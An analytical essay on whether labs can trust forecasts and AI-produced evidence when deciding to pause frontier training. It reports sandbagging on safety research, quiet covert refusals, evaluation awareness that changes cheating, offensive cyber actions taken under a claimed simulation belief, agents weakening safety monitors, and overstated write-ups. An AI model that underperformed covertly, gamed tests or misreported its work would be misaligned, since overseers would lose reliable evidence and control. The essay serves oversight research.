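Economists found this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks the one with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel all bets on the others. According to *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that such markets do not reliably reward accuracy, and that no scoring rule can fully fix this for a single expert if the forecasts determine the decision with certainty.

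Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the market's forecast for wind was already right. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns a reward for the correction. The company makes the worse choice because of how it pays for advice.

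### Why a lab can't randomise

Chen and colleagues describe a solution, which is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the score by that chance. They compare it to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that the assistant never marks. If the assistant picks a question at random and gives more weight to questions that are less likely to be picked, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked every question.

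The lab could therefore continue a random 1% of the runs that it would otherwise stop because of the forecast, and multiply the resulting scores by 100. On average, the forecaster would then score best by being honest about every run. But the lab would sometimes continue a run despite a warning, only because the run was randomly selected. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the decision maker may have to take the worst option available. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) treats the need to choose options with worse forecasts as inefficient and looks for a way to avoid it.

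A company choosing between power sources may reasonably accept an occasional bad investment to get better forecasts, but a bad choice by a frontier lab could injure people who never agreed to the experiment. Doctors randomise patients when they are unsure which treatment is better and the patients consent, whereas the lab would be continuing a run that was too dangerous under its own rule.

A small chance of continuing would also give the lab very little data. The warning system in the earlier example sounded an alarm for 14% of model generations. At four generations a year, a lab that ignored 1% of these alarms would ignore one about every 180 years. To get useful data, the lab would have to regularly take the risk the trigger is meant to prevent. The board might also refuse to follow the lottery when the forecast was alarming, and a forecaster trained on the results would then have no incentive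 to be accurate in those cases.

Randomising in the safer direction is less objectionable. The lab could occasionally pause a run that its forecaster rates as safe, which would delay the run but put nobody in danger. This would help the lab learn what pauses do, but it would still learn nothing about the runs it stops because of an alarm.

### What a lab can score instead

As an alternative that needs no randomness, Chen and colleagues propose asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast. With suitable rewards based on the outcome, the expert does best by recommending the option the decision maker would prefer. A lab that trained an AI adviser this way would have to decide exactly how bad an accident is compared with a delay. The recommendation would also come without a probability that outsiders could compare with a published limit. And the lab would be training a system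 to bring about preferred outcomes, which gives up part of the appeal of an AI that only makes predictions.

Another option is to forecast facts that can still be checked after a pause. If no accident follows a pause, nobody can tell whether one would have happened without it. But if the lab later finishes the same run under stronger safeguards, it can test whether the model can do AI research unaided and score the original 27% forecast. Capability forecasts are therefore easier to check than accident forecasts. Scoring may take months, and it will be impossible if the lab abandons the run or changes the training method.

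The lab can get faster feedback from intermediate measurements. If the pause stops only training, staff can still test the latest saved copy of the model. Before they test it, the forecaster can predict how many research tasks the model will complete, or whether it will pass a harder test that nobody has run yet. The lab can score these predictions whether or not it resumes training.

These scores cover only part of the forecast. Suppose the system gives the saved model a 50% chance of passing the harder test. It thinks the finished model has a 50% chance of being dangerous if the saved one passes, and a 4% chance if it fails. Together these produce the lab's estimate:

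0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.27.

The test will help the lab judge whether the system was right about the chance of passing, but not whether a pass means a 50% chance of danger. If the correct figure were 25%, the overall forecast would have been 14.5%, and the lab would have kept training.

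## When AI systems supply the evidence about AI systems

The imagined lab's harder test works only if the half-trained model performs as well as it can. If a model that could pass fails on purpose, the lab lowers its estimate from 27% to 4% and resumes training.

The lab may also depend on other AI systems to write the questions, grade the answers and summarise the results for the forecaster. The third premise requires all of them to report truthfully. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found cases in which a model put less than full effort into safety work without disclosing it.

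### The work that AI already does

Much of this work consists of reading transcripts, the records labs keep of what their models write and do, because people can read only a tiny fraction of them. When Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations for eleven months, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, out of about 133 million exchanges, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62, plus a random 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

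AI also searched for the incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

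Anthropic has also used Claude to assess how it trains Claude. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model's training tasks were too narrow to teach a model to seek power. Anthropic had no precise definition of "narrow", so it gave the previous model, Opus 4.5, the code for every task and had it score each one from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might reward gaining power or influence in the wider world. The grader failed to run on a small minority of tasks, and none of the others scored above 18.

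In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic later repeated this exercise with a Claude Mythos model. He likes the check but points out that it assumes the model will do each task in the expected way. If a task is impossible, a model may learn to cheat on it even though nothing in the task's description rewards cheating.

The alternative to AI judgement is often the opinions of a few people. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's conclusion about its models' research ability therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

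### Claude's review of a report about Claude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative. An instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of the two main models the report assesses, completed the review in 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave the model access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew.

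Claude began by naming its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the assessment candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- Anthropic's argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data. The mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the data, where a model could learn how to do well on them.
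- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about its models' behaviour. Claude thought the company could have published a less detailed version.

Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. It published the report with the criticisms included.

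An outsider who had only the report could not have made some of these criticisms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the same part of the report for METR using only the company's internal version, while Claude could compare the draft with the records behind it. Abaluck's proposal depends on this kind of access, and Claude's review suggests that an AI evaluator can use it to find significant omissions.

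A favourable report with a few criticisms is weak evidence that Claude was an impartial reviewer. Anthropic trained Claude, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish its findings. Suppose an impartial reviewer would write such a report 60% of the time, and a reviewer biased towards protecting Claude's reputation would do so 40% of the time. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the reviewer was impartial at only 60%. Anthropic would learn more by removing an important fact from a draft and checking whether Claude noticed.

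The review also had no power to delay anything. A lab could give a review that power by requiring a full answer to any major criticism before the model moves to its next stage. Anthropic's explanation that it lacked time is a good argument for such a rule, since a lab is most likely to be short of time when it is hurrying to release something.

### The 26% estimate

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

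A board could easily turn such a figure into a trigger, for example by agreeing to pause if AI leads more than 30% of research. It would then need to know how often the raters are wrong. Let s be the true share of work that AI leads, h the fraction of that work the raters correctly identify, and f the fraction of human-led work that they wrongly credit to AI. The reported share is

r = hs + f(1 − s).

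If the raters identify 70% of AI-led work and wrongly credit AI with 1% of the rest, a reported share of 26% means a true share of about 36%, and the lab would have passed its 30% limit without knowing it. If they identify 90% of AI-led work but wrongly credit AI with 10% of the rest, the true share is 20%.

February's estimate, which was under 1%, helps to check this. If the raters had wrongly credited AI with 10% of human-led work, that estimate would have been at least 10%. If the error rates stayed the same, the raters wrongly credited AI with less than 1% of human-led work in August too, and AI's true share that month was at least 25%. Any large error in the August estimate would then have to be an underestimate, which is the dangerous kind for a trigger because it could delay a pause.

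But the error rates may have changed. It is easy to tell who led a project when a researcher writes all the code or Claude runs the whole project alone. As AI takes on more of the work, mixed cases become more common, such as when a person chooses the question and Claude chooses the experiments. A rater that always credits Claude in these cases would make few mistakes in February and many in August. Anthropic could test for this by having people, and models from other developers, rate a sample of the same projects.

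The speed of the rise limits how much a steady error would affect the timing. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is 4.7 doublings, or one every 39 days. If growth continued at that rate, raters that missed half of all AI-led work would delay the alarm by less than six weeks. That delay would be minor for a lab planning a year ahead, but it would use up most of the seven weeks left in the imagined training run.

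The share of work that AI leads also differs from how much AI speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead, or smaller, if the work Claude leads is less important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also says that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

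Other measures depend less on a rater's opinion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A benchmark called CoBench uses problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, and measures how many a model can trace to their root cause. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and that the company thinks 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Because the answers are already known, a lenient grader could not inflate the score as much, but a model could still score badly on purpose.

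### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects all evidence about how models behave. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue rewards by any available means. After this training, the model cheated more on coding tasks designed to tempt it. When Anthropic described the same tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that the test was meant to measure restraint. The same description made little difference to the version without the extra training.

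A lab that ran only the labelled test would have underestimated the problem. Labs do not usually tell a model that it is being tested, but a capable model may infer this from an artificial setting or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its August assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

The company argues that awareness only partly undermines its tests. Mowshowitz replies that awareness matters most for the models the tests are meant to catch, because a dangerous model has more to gain by passing. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous and that safe models pass the test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1.1%. If dangerous models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 4.7%,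 so the lab learns almost nothing from it.

A model can also treat a real situation as a test. In all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still took offensive actions. A lab therefore cannot rely on a model's stated beliefs to find out whether the model knew it was being tested, or whether that knowledge affected its behaviour.

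### Quiet underperformance

The clearest evidence of sandbagging comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). After staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as research on making AI more capable, but only about 10% when it described the work as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

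The underperformance was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, could do harm if misused, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. But the model did not refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

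Anthropic had a similar experience when it asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave, so that researchers could study them. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but avoided inventing new ones. According to Mowshowitz, staff discovered this only three days later, when they read the research notebook by hand. He blames Anthropic's process more than Claude's values, and argues that if the company wants a model to stop refusing in secret, it has to let the model refuse openly.

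GPT-6 Astra scored higher when the work was about capabilities, so OpenAI's result does not show that the model hides dangerous abilities in capability tests. The risk to a pause trigger is less direct. Building tests for dangerous abilities and looking for flaws in monitors are both safety research. A model that quietly does poor work on these jobs could leave the lab with weak tests, which every later model could then pass without hiding its abilities.

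The same loss on a capability test could also keep a score below a trigger. A drop from 16% to 10% is a loss of three-eighths. If a model able to score 90% on CoBench lost the same proportion, it would score 56%, far below Anthropic's 85% level. Even a loss of six percentage points would put it below that level, at 84%.

### Favouritism and shared errors

A model that grades its own work may favour it without any plan to deceive. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied this in older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models could often tell their own text from that of other models or people. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it also grew. This suggests that hiding the author's name is not enough to prevent the bias, because a model may recognise its own style.

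Labs are tempted to use related models as graders because these models are already available and labs can safely give them confidential material. Opus 4.5 scored the training tasks for Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 reviewed a report about itself. Such graders may have the same blind spots as the models they assess.

Suppose three graders each miss 20% of dangerous cases. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of dangerous cases. But if half of each grader's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they will all miss about 10%, and adding a hundred more graders with the same blind spot would barely reduce that figure. Their agreement that a case is safe would therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears.

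Graders from different companies can have this problem too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models grew more capable.

### Overstated results and self-repaired tests

AI systems also write up much of the evidence. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

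If a model's write-up exaggerates its research results, the lab may think automation is closer than it is and pause too early, but if it exaggerates how well a new safeguard works, the lab may continue when it should stop. In either case, the lab can rerun the experiment and give the forecaster the measured result, as Epoch AI did when it compared the methods directly. This takes more computing power and time than reading a summary, so a hurried lab will be tempted to skip it.

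The software that runs the tests can also fail. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published account of the company's tests of the model, disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this access to influence how the company measured it, but did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

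An ordinary bug could do similar damage. If the software marks correct answers as wrong, the score falls, and a model that fixes the bug improves the evidence. If the model introduces another bug that lowers the score, staff may not notice, because they were not expecting a particular score. A lab can reduce the risk by having a person or an unrelated model approve every change, and by rerunning an older model whose score it already knows. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had also weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases.

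### Honest mistakes and strategic distortion

Most of these failures could happen without any intention to mislead. The AI-run search that missed one of Anthropic's incidents may have been poorly done. A lab can measure unintentional mistakes by testing a grader on cases with known answers, then correct for them. The correction works as long as the grader behaves the same way on real cases.

A model that grades known cases accurately may not grade other cases accurately if it distorts its grades strategically. Such a model can grade accurately when a case looks like a test and give false grades when they seem likely to influence a decision. Its record on known cases would then be excellent, and the lab would trust it more than an honest grader that sometimes makes mistakes.

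Motivated reasoning falls between the two. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies it as one of two alignment problems found in the company's cybersecurity incidents. A model trying to finish a task may accept a convenient belief on weak evidence, such as that a real network is a simulation. This requires no secret plan, but the errors all lean in the same direction, so averaging many judgements will not cancel them out.

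Anthropic's August case for low risk depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act without leaving signs that the company would notice. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but he points out that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with such capabilities might recognise the tests and hide what it can do.

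In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models reach the threshold for automated research check carefully whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems may have manipulated it. Anthropic announced in November that it had reached this threshold, so the recommendation now applies to its own evidence.

### How far the remedies go

The most direct remedy for self-preference is to use graders from other developers. If Claude and a rival company's model review the same draft and only Claude rates it as reassuring, the lab can investigate why they disagree. Outside graders are less useful against blind spots that the models share, and they need access to confidential research. The lab could run an outside model on its own computers, but the developer would have to trust the lab with the model.

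A lab can test whether a grader finds what it should by planting cases with known answers. Anthropic's wider search did this informally, as Claude found all four known incidents again. Four cases are too few to prove much, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. If the lab planted 300 cases and the grader found every one, the lab could be fairly confident that the grader misses fewer than 1% of such cases. The planted cases would have to be realistic, or a model with evaluation awareness would recognise them. The lab would also have to keep them out of its training data, since Claude's review found that some tests had already leaked into it.

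Labs can plant whole models as well as transcripts. Anthropic has deliberately trained models with hidden goals to see whether investigators could find them. Its report on Opus 4.6 describes one such model that readily confessed its goal until researchers gave it intensive further training not to. The company takes this as some evidence that subtle bad goals are hard to create by accident. But most of these experiments used considerably weaker models, and an audit that catches a deliberately built flaw may miss one that developed another way.

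Human spot checks are a good way to verify what a model flags. When Claude Sonnet 5 flagged those 62 transcripts, staff could read every one and decide whether the concern was real. But reading flagged transcripts doesn't show how many cases the model missed. If staff read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found no harmful exchanges, they could rule out a rate above about 1%, but 1% of 133 million is 1.33 million. Random sampling works better for common problems, such as poor effort on research, than for rare ones.

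OpenAI's study suggests another check. A lab can give a model the same task under several descriptions and compare the scores, without needing to know the model's best possible score. A gap shows that the description is affecting the work. If there is no gap, the model may be doing its best each time, or it may be underperforming equally under every description.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could in principle detect dishonesty that does not appear in a model's answers, but it is not yet reliable enough to settle whether a model is honest. Anthropic's August Risk Report defines misalignment by how a reasonable person who fully understood what a model is computing would judge it. As an example of how to gain that understanding, the report gives "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Anthropic drew some reassurance about Opus 4.6 from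 a limited amount of interpretability research on recent models. A lab can use these methods as one more source of evidence, especially when the results contradict what a model says.

All of these checks work better on reports of danger than on reports of safety. If an AI grader flags a suspicious transcript, a person can read it the same day. If the grader reports that 481 million transcripts contain nothing serious, nobody can read them all to confirm it. The imagined lab could therefore let AI evidence raise its estimate immediately, but require a check by people or unrelated models before the same kind of evidence lowers it. This would cause more false alarms, and a model could exploit it to stop the work, but it would prevent the half-trained model from restarting its own training by failing a test.

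## Conflicts of interest and blind spots in a lab's judgement of itself

Even if every AI system in the imagined lab reported truthfully, people would still decide what to ask and which answer to act on. The fourth premise requires that they not distort the result. A company can distort it by favouring convenient answers, but it can also reach a wrong result honestly because nobody looked in the right place. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from Anthropic. According to The Next Web, none of its rivals has published a comparable account of failures in its own safeguards, so this doesn't show that Anthropic is worse than they are at self-assessment.

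### Shopping for a forecast

If the managers doubt the 27% forecast, they can try a different forecasting model, reword the question, leave out a test they consider flawed, or raise the limit. They can also choose which result to show the board if they have run the forecast several times.

Any of these steps might be an improvement, since the question may really be vague or the test broken. But managers who dislike a forecast will look for flaws they would have ignored if it had been 12%.

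Repeated attempts make a low number likely even if nobody tampers with any of them. If each of five versions of a forecast has an independent 30% chance of falling below the trigger, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If the lab had promised to use the median of the five, at least three would have to fall below the trigger, which has only a 16% chance of happening. Real versions share much of their evidence, so running five would give a lab less than an 83% chance of getting at least one below the trigger. Still, an outsider cannot interpret a reported forecast of 18% without knowing how many other versions the lab ran.

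The choice of inputs can matter even more. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report estimates the danger from novel biological weapons. Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon within a decade at 5–20%. Choosing the top of every range instead of the bottom multiplies the answer by 10 × 10 × 4 = 400. The resulting estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If the company's limit were 1 in 1,000, it could justify either pausing or continuing with numbers from its own ranges. Mowshowitz thinks some of the ranges are too low.

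A lab can also choose between measures that disagree. On Anthropic's general capability index, the unreleased Model 2 is about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. On CoBench, Model 2 scores 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5, which is more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to Anthropic's 85% level. Model 2 would therefore bring a pause much closer under a trigger tied to CoBench than under one tied to the index.

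### What a pause would cost the company

The managers who make these choices also run a business. A pause delays sales of a new model, while the lab still pays for the computing time it has booked. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In the autumn of 2026, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid bad news. Its August report concluded that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the company's case but thinks the company obviously cannot be objective about the question.

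OpenAI is under pressure too. Mowshowitz thinks that companies push harder when they are behind, and that Anthropic's success is having a large effect on OpenAI in particular.

A disaster could also ruin the company, which gives shareholders a reason to want an accurate alarm. But they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic's August report estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that the event would cost tens of trillions. Suppose a disaster costs $20 trillion and wipes out a company worth $2 trillion. The shareholders then bear one-tenth of the loss. If a pause costs them as much as it costs the public, their limit under the cost-loss rule is ten times the public's, so a pause that the public would want at a 1% chance of disaster would be in the shareholders' interest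 only at 10%.

This worry about executives long predates the share sale. In a 2024 LessWrong forum discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that the policy left decisions to a chief executive who was "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy models", since holding back might jeopardise the company. Another replied that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would only approve or reject a written case that a model was below a threshold. That reply is less reassuring under the current policy, which gives the same two people the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it.

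But financial incentives do not determine every decision. Anthropic announced that it had met its doubled-progress threshold while it was preparing to sell shares, and news of its six-week release delay came later the same month. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have timed both differently.

### A correct conclusion from weak evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the work needed for research in important fields. In a review published in May, METR agreed with the rating but found that the report did not adequately support it.

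METR's main complaint was about the survey of 16 staff on which the conclusion largely rested. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic framed the survey. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

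The small sample was a serious limitation on its own. Even if all 16 people had said that the model could not do their work, and they were a random sample of such staff, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (at 95% confidence). With 15 answers the figure is 18%, so the miscounted answer made little difference to it. Still, nobody corrected the error before the report went to METR.

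METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own evaluations had found that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of them.

The imagined lab could not use this kind of reassurance, because it has to decide whether to continue before the model is finished. Its forecaster would have only evidence like the original survey, with the same flaws. METR recommended a larger sample, more precise answer options, different framing and more leading indicators of progress. These changes are inexpensive, but a company with no outside reviewer would have had little reason to make them once it had the answer it expected.

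### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised two of the thresholds in its policy while its models were getting close to them.

| Version | Threshold | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April | Automated research | "Two years of 2018–2024 AI progress" in one year became either full replacement of research staff or double the rate of progress expected without AI's help | Readers could take the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
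| 3.3, May | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Models that "significantly help" capable groups became models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The new wording better matches the threat |
| 3.4, July | Automated research | Progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without much AI help, and must seem likely to accelerate further | The threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which is hard to define |

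Anthropic describes the April revision inconsistently. It says on its website that neither of that month's updates significantly changed the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it also calls the updates mostly clarifications, but adds that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect what the company had meant.

The July revision could easily change a verdict. Suppose progress without AI's help would now be slowing to a fivefold gain a year, and the fastest sustained gain before AI contributed much was ninefold a year. Under the April wording, doubling the rate means a 25-fold gain (5 × 5). The July wording also requires the gain to reach 81-fold (9 × 9). A year with a 30-fold gain would therefore meet the April test but not the July one. The July test leaves out AI help that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, but outsiders may care about that help too,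 because the slowdown could end.

The timing of the July wording invites suspicion because it took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. By METR's calculation, the report's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, just under the limit. But Anthropic announced in November that it had met the stricter version, so if the rewording had any effect on the result, it delayed the announcement by a few months.

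The weapons threshold became stricter in one way and looser in another. The February wording covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current wording also covers weapons that could do comparable damage. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for a leading specialist, whereas before it only had to provide significant help. The August report states, according to The Next Web, that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic would have found it harder to say that its models fell short under the old wording. Crossing the threshold would not have required a pause, though. If that happens, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

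Mowshowitz accepts the new wording on automated research but worries that the weapons threshold now covers only one route to disaster. He expects any leading lab to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects labs to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds don't cover, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made release decisions that seem good. He thinks companies should sometimes be able to loosen their rules, but should need much stronger reasons when a model is about to cross a threshold. They should also make some real sacrifices, in his view, to keep a promise they now consider mistaken.

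This is a strong objection to a forecast-triggered pause in particular. The imagined board chose 20% so that nobody could reopen the question under pressure. If the managers can redefine "AI research" when the forecast reaches 27%, an outsider learns little from the published limit. A lab could reduce this problem by judging each model under the wording in force when its training began. It would then have to keep using some bad definitions until a training run ended, which is a minor drawback if runs last twelve weeks.

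### Problems nobody was looking for

Bias and ignorance need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a disinterested person with the same information would have reached the same conclusion. METR had the evidence behind Anthropic's February rating on automated research and found that evidence inadequate, so better or more impartial reasoning could have helped. Two of Anthropic's other failures in 2026 were harder for readers of its reports to notice.

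Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had a gap from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those filters, until April 2026. An internal setting had switched off the filters on contractor platforms, along with the logging that would have let staff notice, so the traffic was never reviewed. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms.

Anthropic published its February Risk Report while this gap was open, and rated the risk of non-novel chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The report did not consider the contractor platforms, so even an honest AI forecaster that read the whole report would have repeated the error. After a later search found no clearly concerning misuse, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. It still raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February to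 "low", and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

Anthropic failed to notice cybersecurity incidents in its own tests. It began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to Amodei from US congressman Greg Casar (2026). Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that the company had not released the logs or said whether the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth, from January, which staff found about seven months after it happened.

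Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity test that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. It also tested new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that read a model's reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident because, like the model, they treated the scenario as a simulation. Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

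Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also too generous. In July, the company called them closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased, and that Claude's own statements didn't justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. The first explanation suited Anthropic, but that doesn't prove the company was biased, because the error could also have come from trying to disclose the incidents quickly.

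Smaller discoveries in the August report support the same conclusion. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic tries to keep a model's written reasoning away from the process that scores its work, so that the model does not learn to write reasoning that raises its score. Mowshowitz reports that the reasoning had leaked to the scoring process in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had also failed unnoticed for several model generations.

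These failures weaken a common argument that risk is low because staff would notice if something were badly wrong. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal dangerous behaviour. The company did not notice three real attacks until another company's disclosure prompted it to look.

A lab can allow for problems it has not yet found. Anthropic did something like this in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of the added uncertainty. The imagined lab could likewise add a margin to its forecast based on how often its past assessments had missed something.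 Anthropic's February report rated four kinds of risk, and within six months the company had corrected one rating because of a gap that existed when the report was published. One report is not enough to estimate how often assessments miss something, but it is a reason to doubt that the margin should be zero.

Words such as "low" have no agreed boundaries, which also lets a company choose how to label its own risks. Mowshowitz, for example, would have been inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". A numerical forecast removes the freedom to choose a label, but it doesn't protect against a problem that nobody has recorded.

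### Who pays the assessor

Many industries use outside auditors to avoid this kind of self-judgement, but companies often choose and pay those auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests how much that matters in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India.

Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution each year. Under the rules, an audit firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

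The experiment covered 473 factories, of which the researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

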